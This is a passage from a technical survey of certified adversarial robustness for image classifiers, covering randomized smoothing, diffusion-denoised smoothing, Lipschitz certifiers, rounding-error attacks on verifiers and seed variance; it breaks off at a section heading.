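Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.33. If we know nothing more about the other classes, p_B = 1 − p_A and the formula becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

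### Why a half-space is the worst case

Suppose an attacker moves the input from x to x + δ. We know only that f assigns class A to at least a share p_A of the noisy copies of x. The guarantee must hold for every such f, so we must find the smallest share of the noisy copies of x + δ that any such f could assign to A.

Imagine an opponent who designs f to make that share as small as possible. The opponent has to label a region holding a share p_A of the old cloud as A, and would like the region to hold little of the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old is

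exp(δ·z/σ² + constant).

This ratio grows as z moves in the direction of δ and stays constant in directions perpendicular to δ. The opponent's best plan is to label the points with the lowest ratio as A until the labelled region holds a share p_A of the old cloud. Swapping part of this region for an outside part that is equally probable under the old cloud cannot reduce A's share of the new cloud. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 to find the most powerful statistical test between two hypotheses. Here the region is a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ.

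The rest of the calculation takes place along a single line. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) away from x, and the attacker's move brings the centre of the cloud closer to it by ‖δ‖, the length of δ. Class A therefore keeps a share of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ).

With two classes, A wins as long as this exceeds one half, which holds for every ‖δ‖ below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). In the example with σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.99, a move of 1 leaves A with at least 63% of the votes, and a move of 1.16 could reduce that share to 50%. With more classes, by the same reasoning, a rival's share is at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_B) + ‖δ‖/σ). The lower bound for A and the upper bound for the rival meet at ‖δ‖ = R.

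No one can prove a larger radius without more information about f, because f could be the half-space classifier, whose smoothed prediction changes just beyond R. For two-class linear classifiers, which are half-spaces, the theorem gives the exact radius. For example, the linear classifier with a margin of 10 in the first section had an exact radius of 2. With σ = 1, it assigns 97.7% of the noisy copies to A, and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is 2. For other networks, the theorem's radius can be smaller than the true one. In the small ReLU network with σ = 0.5, the 98.4% share gives a radius of 1.07 at x = 0, while g changes its prediction at about 1.2.

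Averaging over noise is also linked to Lipschitz bounds. Cohen and colleagues point to later work showing that, for any f, the function Φ⁻¹(Pr(f(x + noise) = A)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ. Averaging thus gives a known Lipschitz constant even if the network's own constant is enormous. The designer no longer has to restrict the layers, but the method needs more computation at run time.

Neither the formula for R nor the Lipschitz constant includes d, the number of input values, even though the length of the noise grows with d. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has a length of about 194, more than 160 times the radius of 1.16. Only the part of the noise that points along δ affects the proof, and that part has standard deviation σ whatever the value of d. The network, however, has to classify images with all of the noise added. An ordinary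 classifier is not trained on such images and usually fails on them, so Cohen and colleagues trained their base classifiers on noisy copies.

### The certification algorithm

Nobody can calculate the vote shares of a deep network exactly, so the algorithm estimates them from samples. It first classifies a small batch of noisy copies, typically 100, and takes the most frequent class as its candidate. Then it classifies a much larger batch of fresh copies, typically 100,000, and counts how many receive the candidate class. A one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval turns the count into a lower bound on p_A. If the bound exceeds one half, the algorithm returns the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p_A), using the bound as the value of p_A; otherwise it abstains.

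The second batch must be fresh because the first was used to choose the class. A class that leads in a small batch may do so partly by luck, so counting those votes again would bias the estimate upwards.

Suppose 99,100 of the 100,000 copies receive the candidate class. With a permitted error rate of 0.001, the lower bound is about 0.990, and for σ = 0.5 the radius is 1.16. If all 100,000 copies receive the candidate class, the bound is still only 0.001^(1/100,000), or 0.99993, because a few untested copies could be classified differently. The radius is then 3.81σ, or about 1.9, the largest possible with these settings. A million unanimous copies would raise this limit to about 2.2, and doubling it from 1.9 to 3.8 would take hundreds of trillions.

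Because of this limit, choosing very little noise gives only a small certified radius. In the small ReLU network, noise with σ = 0.1 almost never leaves the A region around x = 0, and exact vote shares would give a radius of 1.19, but with 100,000 samples the algorithm can certify only 0.38. Larger radii need a larger σ, which makes the images harder to classify.

Certifying one input takes 100,100 runs of the base classifier, compared with one run for a network with a known Lipschitz constant. Cohen and colleagues took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds per ImageNet image on one graphics card. At that speed, certifying the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set would take more than 1,500 hours, and *RRISE* (2026) gives the same figure. Cullen and colleagues note that the runs are independent, so many processors can share them. They also write that Lipschitz methods can be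 ten times faster than smoothing but often certify smaller radii.

Some recent work tries to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* studies whether computation from earlier inputs can replace most of the runs on a new one. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) approximates the network by a linear function near the input, calculates how the noise passes through that function, and reports certification nearly ten times faster. The theorem still requires a true lower bound on p_A, so these shortcuts give a guarantee only if they account for their approximation error.

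### What the certificate covers

The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier g. The base classifier f may still have adversarial examples very close to x, so running f alone to save time provides no guarantee.

The certificate is also statistical. With an error rate of 0.001, the algorithm returns a radius that is too large, or the wrong class, in at most one run out of a thousand. Over 50,000 images, that allows up to 50 wrong certificates on average, with no way to tell which ones they are. Users can lower the error rate with little loss of certified accuracy.

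In use, the system must classify inputs that someone may already have altered. Running 100,000 noisy copies for every prediction is too slow, so Cohen and colleagues use a smaller vote with a statistical test, and abstain when the lead is too small. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds and the system abstained on 12% of ordinary test images, compared with 1% when it used 10,000 copies.

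An attacker can make abstentions much more common. If the certified radius is again 1.16 and the attacker moves the input by 1.1, A still has a majority under the theorem, but in the worst case its share is only 55%. With two classes and an error rate of 0.001, A needs at least 67 votes out of 100 to pass the test, so at that share the system would abstain about 99% of the time. The certificate rules out a wrong answer, up to the permitted error rate, but does not guarantee that the system will answer.

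### Removing the noise first

The theorem holds for every base classifier, including one made of two networks in sequence. Hadi Salman and colleagues used this in 2020 for denoised smoothing, in which one network removes the noise and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The classifier needs no special training, but with purpose-built denoisers they reached a certified accuracy of only 33% on ImageNet at a radius of 0.5, while Cohen and colleagues had reached 49%.

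Diffusion models are much better denoisers. They learn to generate images by reversing a process that gradually adds Gaussian noise, so they are trained to remove that kind of noise. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combined an existing diffusion model of 552 million parameters with an existing classifier of 305 million. At step t, a diffusion model is trained on images scaled by √α_t plus noise of variance 1 − α_t, where α_t falls from 1 towards 0 as t increases. The algorithm therefore finds the step at which (1 − α_t)/α_t = σ², multiplies the noisy image by √α_t, and uses the model to estimate the clean image.

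It does this in a single step, although image generation uses hundreds. One step is faster and gives better accuracy. Carlini and colleagues suggest that accuracy is better because the first step has all the available information about the image, while each later step adds new noise and can only destroy some of it.

At a radius of 0.5, this combination reached a certified accuracy of 71.1%, 14 percentage points above the previous best, without training anything. At a radius of 3.0 it reached only 13.1%, compared with 23.4% for the best specially trained classifier. Strong noise erases so much of a photograph that the denoiser has to fill in missing details, and the result may show the wrong object.

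In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) attribute part of the loss to a mismatch between the denoiser and the classifier. The denoised image equals the clean image plus σ times the denoiser's error in estimating the noise, so it differs from the images the classifier was trained on. To correct for this, they draw random noise, adjust it by gradient ascent to increase the classifier's loss after denoising, and train the classifier on the result. The certificate stays valid because only the base classifier changes.

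The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, with the noise level in brackets.

| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Hedayatnia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (σ = 0.25) | 71.1% (σ = 0.25) | 74% (σ = 0.5) |
| 1.0 | 37% (σ = 0.5) | 54.3% (σ = 0.5) | 64% (σ = 0.5) |
| 2.0 | 19% (σ = 1.0) | 29.5% (σ = 1.0) | 40% (σ = 1.0) |
| 3.0 | 12% (σ = 1.0) | 13.1% (σ = 1.0) | 29% (σ = 1.0) |
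| Noisy copies per image | 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Images tested | 500 | 1,000 | 100 |

(Cohen and colleagues print σ = 0.5 for their result at radius 2.0, but this must be a slip, since 100,000 samples cannot certify more than 1.9 at that noise level.)

The newest figures are the highest in the table and also the least certain. With only 100 test images, a result of 74% is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 64% to 82%. The same paper provides a fairer comparison by testing the earlier method with a classifier trained on randomly chosen denoised images. That version scored 68% at radius 0.5 and 22% at 3.0, so the harder training cases added six or seven points. At radius 3.0 with σ = 1.0, an image qualifies only if at most three of its 10,000 noisy copies receive a different label.

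Each of those copies must pass through both networks. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) report in *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising* that DensePure, a variant that uses several denoising steps and repeated votes, can take 52 minutes to certify one ImageNet image with 10,000 copies. They replace the two networks with one. It first learns to give similar internal representations to versions of the same image at neighbouring noise levels, and different ones to different images. It then learns the class labels. They report that this raises certified accuracy on ImageNet by 5.3% on average over the method of Carlini and colleagues, with one eighty-fifth of the computation.

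Accuracy still falls sharply when the noise is very strong. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) measured the share of ImageNet images that single-step denoising classifies correctly with a provable majority, however small the radius. This share fell from 62.0% at σ = 1.0 to 26.8% at σ = 2.0. Their own method denoises in many steps, guides each step towards the original image, and uses differential privacy to track how much the steps together depend on that image. With five votes per noisy copy, it scored 60.4% at σ = 1.0 and 32.0% at σ = 2.0. The test used 250 images, so the gain of about five points at σ = 2.0 could be partly chance.

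### The cost of large ℓ∞ radii

All these radii are in ℓ2 distance. As with the Lipschitz certificates in the previous section, an ℓ2 radius of R guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of only R/√d. For ImageNet, √d is 388, so even the radius of 3.0 in the table guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of slightly less than 2/255.

Certifying an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255 would require R = 12.2. Since 100,000 samples can certify at most 3.81σ, σ would have to be at least 3.2, which is more than three times the range from black to white and above the σ = 2 at which accuracy has already collapsed.

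In 2020, three groups of researchers asked whether a different noise distribution could do better. Aounon Kumar and colleagues proved that if the noise is drawn independently from the same distribution for every input value, with a fixed spread, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. Avrim Blum and colleagues allowed any distribution, including noise correlated between pixels. They showed that protecting every possible base classifier against ℓ∞ changes of size ε requires noise with a standard deviation of order ε√d in nearly all pixels. Greg Yang and colleagues used the geometry of norms and found a similar limit, that smoothing cannot achieve useful certified accuracy at ℓ∞ radii much above the order of 1/√d.

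These proofs assume, as does the tight theorem of Cohen and colleagues, that the certificate uses no information about f except its vote shares. They still apply when a denoiser is added, because the denoiser is part of f, but they do not cover certificates that use more information. Double sampling, which Linyi Li and colleagues introduced in 2022, also measures the votes under a second noise distribution. If the base classifier is right on almost all noise vectors up to a certain length, the provable ℓ2 radius can grow in proportion to √d, which cancels the loss in the conversion to ℓ∞. Whether a real network meets that condition at high noise has to be tested empirically.

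The limits also do not determine how much noise a classifier can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues argue that it can tolerate more at higher resolution. For example, averaging each 4 × 4 block of a 224 × 224 image produces a 56 × 56 version and divides the standard deviation of the noise by four. A classifier that works at σ = 0.5 on the small image can therefore be used at σ = 2 on the large one, by averaging first. The ℓ2 radius becomes four times larger, but so does √d, so extra pixels that only repeat what their neighbours show leave the ℓ∞ radius unchanged.

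The conversion weakens the guarantee less on small images. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 guarantees an ℓ∞ radius of about 2.3/255. At that ℓ2 radius, Carlini and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 65.5% for a version with a fine-tuned classifier, and an accuracy of 91.2% on unaltered images. CNN-7, the network from the previous section, had a certified accuracy of 66.0% at 2/255 but an accuracy of only 83.5% on unaltered images. Smoothing gives nearly the same guarantee here with fewer errors on unaltered images, although its classifier was pretrained on a much larger collection of photographs. CNN-7 does better at 8/255, where its certified accuracy is 35.5%. Smoothing would need an ℓ2 radius of 1.74 to give that guarantee, and the certified accuracy of the smoothed classifiers had already fallen to 35.5% at a radius of 1.0.

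## What a certified radius does not show

A certificate proves that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, as the constant classifier in the first section shows. In Cullen and colleagues' version, the same class gets 75% of the votes under random noise for every input. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula then gives every input a certified radius of 0.34.

Trained networks also receive certificates for wrong answers. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, applied a Lipschitz certifier to a fully connected network on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. It certified 46.1% of the predictions at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141, but only 36.0% were both certified and correct, so about 22% of the certified predictions were wrong. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*,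 reports a network for a two-class particle-physics task with 71.9% accuracy and 82.9% of its predictions certified. About a quarter of those certified predictions were wrong. A certificate can still be evidence of correctness, since 78% of the certified predictions on CIFAR-10 were correct, compared with 40% of the others.

### Inputs that someone has already altered

The small ReLU network from the earlier sections predicts class A between −1.2 and 1.2 and class B elsewhere. Suppose an attacker moves an input from 0, where the certified radius is 1.2, to 3. The network gives the altered input the wrong class with a certified radius of 1.8, and the user sees only this input.

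Cullen and colleagues conclude that a certificate does not show whether anyone has tampered with an input. Altered inputs may tend to lie close to a decision boundary and so have small radii, but no theorem guarantees this. In their view, the only dependable warning sign is a missing certificate.

A certificate on a received input can show that an attacker did not change the model's answer if the user knows a limit on how far the attacker can move an input. If that limit is ε and the received input has a certified radius of at least ε, the original input lies inside the certified ball, so the model would have given it the same class. In the example, the radius of 1.8 shows that no attacker limited to 1.8 could have changed the answer, but this attacker moved the input by 3. The limit has to come from knowledge of the situation because it cannot be derived from the proof.

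### The charge of "security theater"

In their 2025 position paper, Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates may currently provide more "security theater" than security. They worry about how people will read the word "guarantee", because a company that believes its model is certifiably robust may drop other security measures or stop improving the model. They compare this to differential privacy, where a formal guarantee can become advertising if a system's developers are not open about the guarantee's terms.

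They add that certificates can help attackers. A published radius tells an attacker that there is no adversarial example inside it, so the search can begin further out. For this reason they want only trusted users to see the radii. (An attacker who has the network's weights can often calculate the radius anyway, so secrecy mainly hinders attackers without them.)

Cullen and colleagues accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but expect the false sense of security to outweigh the benefit. They also respond to the objection that certificates are still a research tool for technical users who understand the limits, arguing that people without that knowledge will rely on the results too, especially as certified systems spread.

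The first objection is stronger than their reply suggests. A certificate rules out every attack within its radius, including those not yet invented, whereas defences built against known attacks have repeatedly failed against new ones, as the same paper recounts. The paper has no data on users of certified models, so it can't establish whether certificates make them complacent.

The argument of Cullen and colleagues does not hold for certified accuracy measured on a test set, because this figure counts only correct predictions. A constant classifier scores only 10% on ten equally common classes. But researchers can calculate certified accuracy only because they know the labels of the test images. The argument still holds for single inputs in use, where the label is unknown and the user cannot tell whether a particular certified prediction is correct.

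### Converting a radius from one norm to another

A certificate for one norm gives some protection in another, but often very little. If a prediction is stable within an ℓp distance of r, and the input has d values, then it is also stable within an ℓq distance of

r, if q is smaller than p;
r · d^(1/q − 1/p), if q is larger than p.

The second line gives the division by √d that earlier sections used to convert an ℓ2 radius to an ℓ∞ radius. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 converts to an ℓ∞ radius of 0.009, or about 2.3/255. If an attacker changes every value by 3/255, which is still hard to see, the image moves an ℓ2 distance of 0.65 and leaves the certified ball.

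An ℓ∞ radius of 0.009 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 0.009, because an attacker may put the whole change into a single value. Converting an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 to ℓ∞ and back therefore shrinks it by a factor of 55. Neither certificate covers an attacker who turns one black pixel white, which changes three colour values by 1 each and gives an ℓ2 distance of 1.73.

Cullen and colleagues show that these conversions cannot be improved without more information about the model. An attacker who can choose the norm will choose one in which the certificate is weak. Cullen and colleagues recommend certifying against the attack a system is likely to face, for example by counting inserted and deleted characters when the input is a sequence.

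Converting between norms also complicates comparisons between methods. Murray compared his Lipschitz certifier, which works in ℓ2, with GPUPoly, a linear-relaxation verifier that works in ℓ∞. He gave GPUPoly an easier task, using the largest ℓ∞ ball that fits inside his own ℓ2 ball. In exact arithmetic, GPUPoly reached a certified accuracy of 97.1% on handwritten digits, against 95.4% for his method, but this does not show that it is the stronger tool. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, it reached only 49.4%, against 79.5%. The second result is informative because GPUPoly lost despite its easier task, although the networks had been trained in a way that favours Lipschitz bounds.

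### When the right answer changes inside the ball

A larger certified radius is an improvement only if every image in the ball should have the same label. On images with pixel values from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ ball of radius 0.5 around any image contains the grey image whose pixels are all 0.5. Two images with different predictions therefore cannot both have a certified radius of 0.5, so a classifier with this radius on every image must give them all the same label.

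In 2019, Jörn-Henrik Jacobsen and colleagues drew attention to changes that alter what an image shows but not the model's response. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studied such changes within a norm ball. An invariance-based adversarial example changes the true class while the prediction stays the same, the reverse of an ordinary adversarial example. If a certificate covers the altered image, the model provably misclassifies it.

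For each image x, let ε* be the distance to the nearest image that people would assign to another class. If the certified radius is below ε*, larger changes that leave the meaning intact may still fool the model. If the radius exceeds ε*, the model must give the wrong answer somewhere in the ball. No single radius avoids both problems under an ℓp norm, because a change that alters the class can be smaller than one that does not. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple in an ImageNet photograph, which moved the image by an ℓ2 distance of 19, and showed that random noise of the same size does not affect what people see. Constructing a distance measure that places every image closer to its own class than to any other is as hard as the classification task itself, because comparing a new image with labelled examples would then classify it perfectly.

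They tested how much this matters on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. For each of 100 test digits, a program looked for the closest digit of another class, allowing for small rotations and shifts. It then used that digit to alter the original within a fixed ℓ∞ limit. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label. With a limit of 0.3, this happened for 21% of the program's images and 26% of the handmade ones. With a limit of 0.4, the figures were 37% and 88%.

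The researchers then took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at a radius of 0.4. On the program's images for that budget, it gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from the certificate. But its labels matched the people's on only 63% of those images and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof and the certified accuracy were correct, but the postcondition "same label as the original" was wrong for many of the images it covered.

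An undefended network's labels matched people's on 51% of the program's successful alterations at 0.4, compared with 8% to 27% for five networks built or trained for robustness. These percentages come from a few dozen images, so the order of the robust networks means little, but all five fell well below the undefended one. Ordinary test accuracy does not reveal the problem because the test set contains nothing like the altered digits. A network can also rely on a feature that is stable but only accidentally related to the class. In MNIST, the number of bright pixels helps to identify an 8 and still does so after changes of 0.4. Training on rotated and shifted digits reduced the problem, but networks that were also trained for large radii still did worse than the undefended one.

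How far this applies to photographs depends on the radius. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which changes of 25/255 reliably misled people about CIFAR-10 images, and changes of 32/255 could blend one class into another. The usual radii of 2/255 and 8/255 are well below that. The largest ImageNet radius in the previous section, 3.0, is far below the change of size 19 that turned a goldfinch into a pineapple, although a smaller object would need a smaller change.

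Ambiguous images can also make a network look less robust than it is. If an image labelled 0 resembles a 6, a network that changes its answer from 0 to 6 inside the ball has not clearly made a mistake. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) examined α,β-CROWN's counterexamples for one MNIST network at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.03 and judged by eye that 79 of 695 (11%) were of this kind. (They print 12.86%, but their counts give 11.4%.) For one CIFAR-10 network, the count was 35 of 615 (6%).

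### Flaws in the certifying program

The theorem behind a certified radius guarantees nothing if the program that computes the radius contains a mistake. Tobler and colleagues found three flaws in a published Lipschitz certifier by Klas Leino and colleagues. One was in a rescaling step that added a billionth to a number to avoid dividing by zero. When a layer's weights were very small, this addition made the computed Lipschitz constant too low. An attacker can exploit this by repeatedly halving the weights of one layer and doubling those of the next, which leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. When an ordinary digit classifier was altered this way, the certifier reported a certified accuracy of 98.4% at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the test images.

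The second flaw allowed inputs whose class scores were all equal to be certified at any radius, even though they lie on a decision boundary, where a tiny change can alter the prediction. The third was that rounding could turn a tiny Lipschitz constant into 0.

Even without these flaws, the method could not guarantee a valid radius. It estimated a matrix's spectral norm, the most the matrix can stretch any vector, by power iteration, which measures how much the matrix stretches a trial vector. The estimate can be too low but never too high, so dividing the margin by it can give too large a radius. Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, whose estimates approach the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, takes the square root of the sum of the final matrix's squared entries, and then takes one more square root for each replacement. For a 128 × 128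 matrix, the first estimate can be about eleven times the true value, but in exact arithmetic eleven rounds reduce the excess to about 0.1%.

They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in program verifier, and proved that the code never certifies a prediction that is not robust. The certifier calculates with exact fractions. On the digit classifier, it certified 95.74% of the test images at a radius of 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the unverified program. Computing the Lipschitz bounds for the CIFAR-10 network took 19 hours. After that, each prediction took about 8 milliseconds.

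### Rounding in the deployed network

The Dafny proof describes a network that calculates with real numbers. Such a proof can fail for a deployed network, because deployed networks use floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits. In the common 32-bit format, neighbouring numbers near one million are 0.0625 apart, so adding a million to 1.23 and then subtracting it gives 1.25.

Murray, who also worked on the Dafny certifier, searched for false certificates. For networks trained in the normal way, he found them only at radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. At the standard radii, he found none for any test image.

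Murray then assumed that an attacker controls the weights. He added one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the digit classifier and gave the output layer constants that cancel the addition. In exact arithmetic, almost nothing changes, and the Lipschitz bounds stay the same. In floating-point arithmetic, the rounding errors grow about a million times larger. The network kept an accuracy of 98.3%, and the Dafny certifier's method still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at a radius of 0.3. For 24 of them, he found another image within the radius that the running network classified differently. The same change produced at least 204 false certificates on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10, where they made up 7.9% of those issued.

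A larger Lipschitz constant cannot fix this, because rounding can make the output jump between two inputs that are arbitrarily close. Murray's certifier instead calculates how far rounding could move the scores anywhere in the ball and requires the margin to cover that as well. It rejected every false certificate he had found. The table gives its certified accuracy for 32-bit networks. The last column shows how much of the loss he recovered by also measuring the network's values in a higher-precision run.

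| Data and ℓ2 radius | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 95.4% | 95.2% | 95.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.25 | 79.5% | 78.5% | 79.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.141 | 36.0% | 17.0% | 27.5% |
| Letters and digits in 47 classes, 0.3 | 71.3% | 68.3% | 70.1% |

The loss is large on CIFAR-10 because the bound on rounding error grows with the size of the numbers in the network, and those numbers are large relative to the radius. The loss disappears with 64-bit numbers, but the method certifies nothing with 16-bit numbers. A computer has checked the proofs of Murray's theorems, but not the Python program that applies them.

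Murray summarises earlier attacks that exploited rounding against other tools. Kai Jia and Martin Rinard defeated complete verifiers by searching for inputs almost exactly ε from a decision boundary. Dániel Zombori and colleagues built networks with a hidden trigger that a complete verifier missed. In *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), Attila Szász and colleagues made the computing environment the trigger, so that a network misbehaves only when the machine adds numbers in a certain order or with a certain precision. Jiankai Jin and colleagues attacked the certifier's own arithmetic, where rounding can produce too large a radius. Murray notes that most leading verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, assume exact arithmetic in the network and in their own calculations.

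Rounding can leave it unclear whether a network satisfies a property. In earlier years, the verification competition VNN-COMP allowed a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample to it. Ladner and colleagues describe the rule for 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly, and the organisers run the network on it with a fixed version of a standard program. If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample is valid and any tool that claimed a proof loses points. If the output violates it only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found the counterexample gets full points, but the others keep theirs. This makes the scoring repeatable, but it doesn't settle the doubtful cases, because the standard program also rounds and another machine might give a different output.

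### Differences between training seeds

A certificate applies to only one set of weights. A number called the seed determines the random initial weights and the order of the training data, so two runs of the same code with different seeds produce different networks. Le and Cao (2026), in *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, measured how much certified robustness varies with the seed. They trained ten small networks on MNIST, identical except for the seed, and stopped each at a test accuracy of 99.4%. They trained ten others to recognise frost in images of the surface of Mars, up to an accuracy of 84%. For every network, they then tried to certify the first 100 test images using α,β-CROWN, with a limit of five minutes per image.

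| Images | ℓ∞ radius | Mean share certified | Standard deviation between seeds | Correlation between halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.006 | 81.6% | 22.3 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.007 | 54.3% | 28.9 points | 0.99 |
| MNIST | 0.008 | 22.3% | 20.5 points | 0.97 |
| Mars frost | 0.0003 | 77.3% | 6.0 points | 0.83 |
| Mars frost | 0.0006 | 62.1% | 5.9 points | 0.31 |
| Mars frost | 0.0009 | 39.1% | 11.8 points | 0.73 |

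Among the MNIST networks, accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.06 points, while the share of certified images had a standard deviation of up to 28.9 points. That share differed by as much as 83 points between the best and worst seeds.

The last column shows whether the seeds that did well on the first 50 images also did well on the other 50. On MNIST they did, so the networks really differ in how certifiable they are, and a developer could select a good one and confirm it on fresh images. Le and Cao object to selecting seeds this way because it treats the seed as a setting to tune. On the Mars images, the correlation between the two halves fell to 0.31 at one radius, but with only ten networks, that figure is compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.8.

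Le and Cao compare these deviations with the improvements claimed in eleven papers on certified robustness, none of which reported confidence intervals. The largest improvements ranged from 2 to 10 points, less than the highest standard deviation on either set of images. They conclude that many of the claimed improvements are unconvincing.

Three things weaken the comparison. Le and Cao describe only ordinary training, while most of the eleven papers train for robustness, and robust training may give more consistent results. They also chose radii at which only some images can be certified, where a slight difference between networks has the largest effect. Finally, an image counts as uncertified if the verifier runs out of time, so some of the variation may come from how hard the networks are to verify. Still, their results are a reason to repeat training before ranking two methods. The competition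 networks discussed earlier included a narrow and a wide version for each task, and their certified accuracies at 8/255 differed by less than one point. A change of seed alone might reverse that difference.

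## Properties that must hold for every input

Even a large collection of local certificates covers almost none of the possible inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, so if each is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the possible images form a 3,072-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. An ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 is a smaller cube with sides of length 16/255, and it fills at most (16/255)³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁴, of the larger cube. Certificates of this radius for all 10,000 test images would together cover at most about 10⁻³⁶⁹⁰ of it.

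Volume is a poor measure of coverage, though, because nearly all of the cube is coloured noise that no camera would record. A better measure is how often a new photograph falls inside an already certified ball. This almost never happens, because a new photograph differs from every earlier one by much more than 8/255 in at least some pixel values. The user can try to certify each photograph as it arrives, but the developer cannot promise success in advance.

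Small balls can cover the whole domain when a network has few inputs. If a controller takes five numbers, each between 0 and 1, a ball of radius 0.1 fills 0.03% of the domain, and 3,125 such balls cover all of it. The best-known proofs about whole regions of inputs concern the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks, which have five inputs each.

### Why no classifier is robust everywhere

A classifier that never abstains and predicts two or more classes cannot be robust everywhere. For images and a radius of 8/255, this follows from dividing the straight line between two images with different predicted classes into 32 equal steps. No step changes any colour value by more than 1/32, which is slightly less than 8/255, but the predicted class must change during at least one step.

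The argument does not depend on how the classifier works, so it applies even to one that never makes a mistake. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks’ Global Robustness*, therefore exclude inputs near a decision boundary from their definition of global robustness. Other definitions exclude them in different ways, and each guarantee is more useful the more real inputs it still covers.

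### Abstaining near a boundary

In 2021, Klas Leino and colleagues gave the classifier an extra output for abstaining. The resulting property is that two inputs within ε of each other may get different answers only if one answer is an abstention. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (Boetius and Leue, 2023) states this property in the same pairwise form that Cullen and colleagues use.

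A network with a known Lipschitz constant L can be built so that it never assigns different classes to two inputs within distance ε of each other. It abstains unless the top class leads by more than √2 Lε, the lead needed for a certified radius of ε.

The small ReLU network from the earlier sections changes class at −1.2 and 1.2. For ε = 0.5, it must abstain wherever the lead is 0.5 or less, which is where |x| lies between 0.7 and 1.7. If the inputs are spread evenly between −3 and 3, this is a third of them. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives a bound of 2, while the network's true constant is 1. The guarantee is still valid with the looser bound, but the threshold and the share of abstentions both double.

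Abstention rates vary widely among trained networks. Under this rule, the CIFAR-10 network that Tobler and colleagues certified at an ℓ2 radius of 0.141 would abstain on 53.9% of the test images, and their digit classifier, at a radius of 0.3, on about 4%. Reports of the guarantee need to include these rates, because a network that always abstains also satisfies the property. As with smoothing, an attacker can force abstentions. The network is guaranteed to still answer after a change of ε only if its lead is more than 2√2 Lε, twice the threshold.

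### Finding the lowest safe confidence

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measure confidence by the margin. They call a classifier δ-globally robust for a class if every input assigned to that class with a margin of at least δ stays in it under all permitted changes. Their program, VHAGaR, searches for the smallest such δ. A user who abstains when the margin is below that value gets the same guarantee about pairs as with the extra output, but the threshold is calculated for the particular network and change. VHAGaR handles ℓ∞ changes as well as brightness, contrast, rotation, translation, patches and occlusion.

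VHAGaR treats the search for δ as an optimisation problem and bounds δ from above and below. An input that changes class despite having a certain margin shows that δ must be higher, and a proof that no such input exists above some margin gives an upper limit. In one test, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen asked how confident a network must be that a handwritten digit is a 2 before blacking out a 3 × 3 square in the middle cannot change the prediction to a 3. VHAGaR found the exact value within three hours, while the general-purpose verifier Marabou left a gap of 86.6 between its limits. Methods that only try sample images gave about a third of the true value, so a user who relied on them would trust predictions that the black square can change.

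The threshold does not show how many inputs exceed it. Nearly every real photograph might exceed a δ of 20, or none might, so the user has to use test data to count how many do. The search also covers every possible image, including noise. One noise image that gets a high score and then changes class raises the threshold for photographs too.

### Sampling the whole distribution

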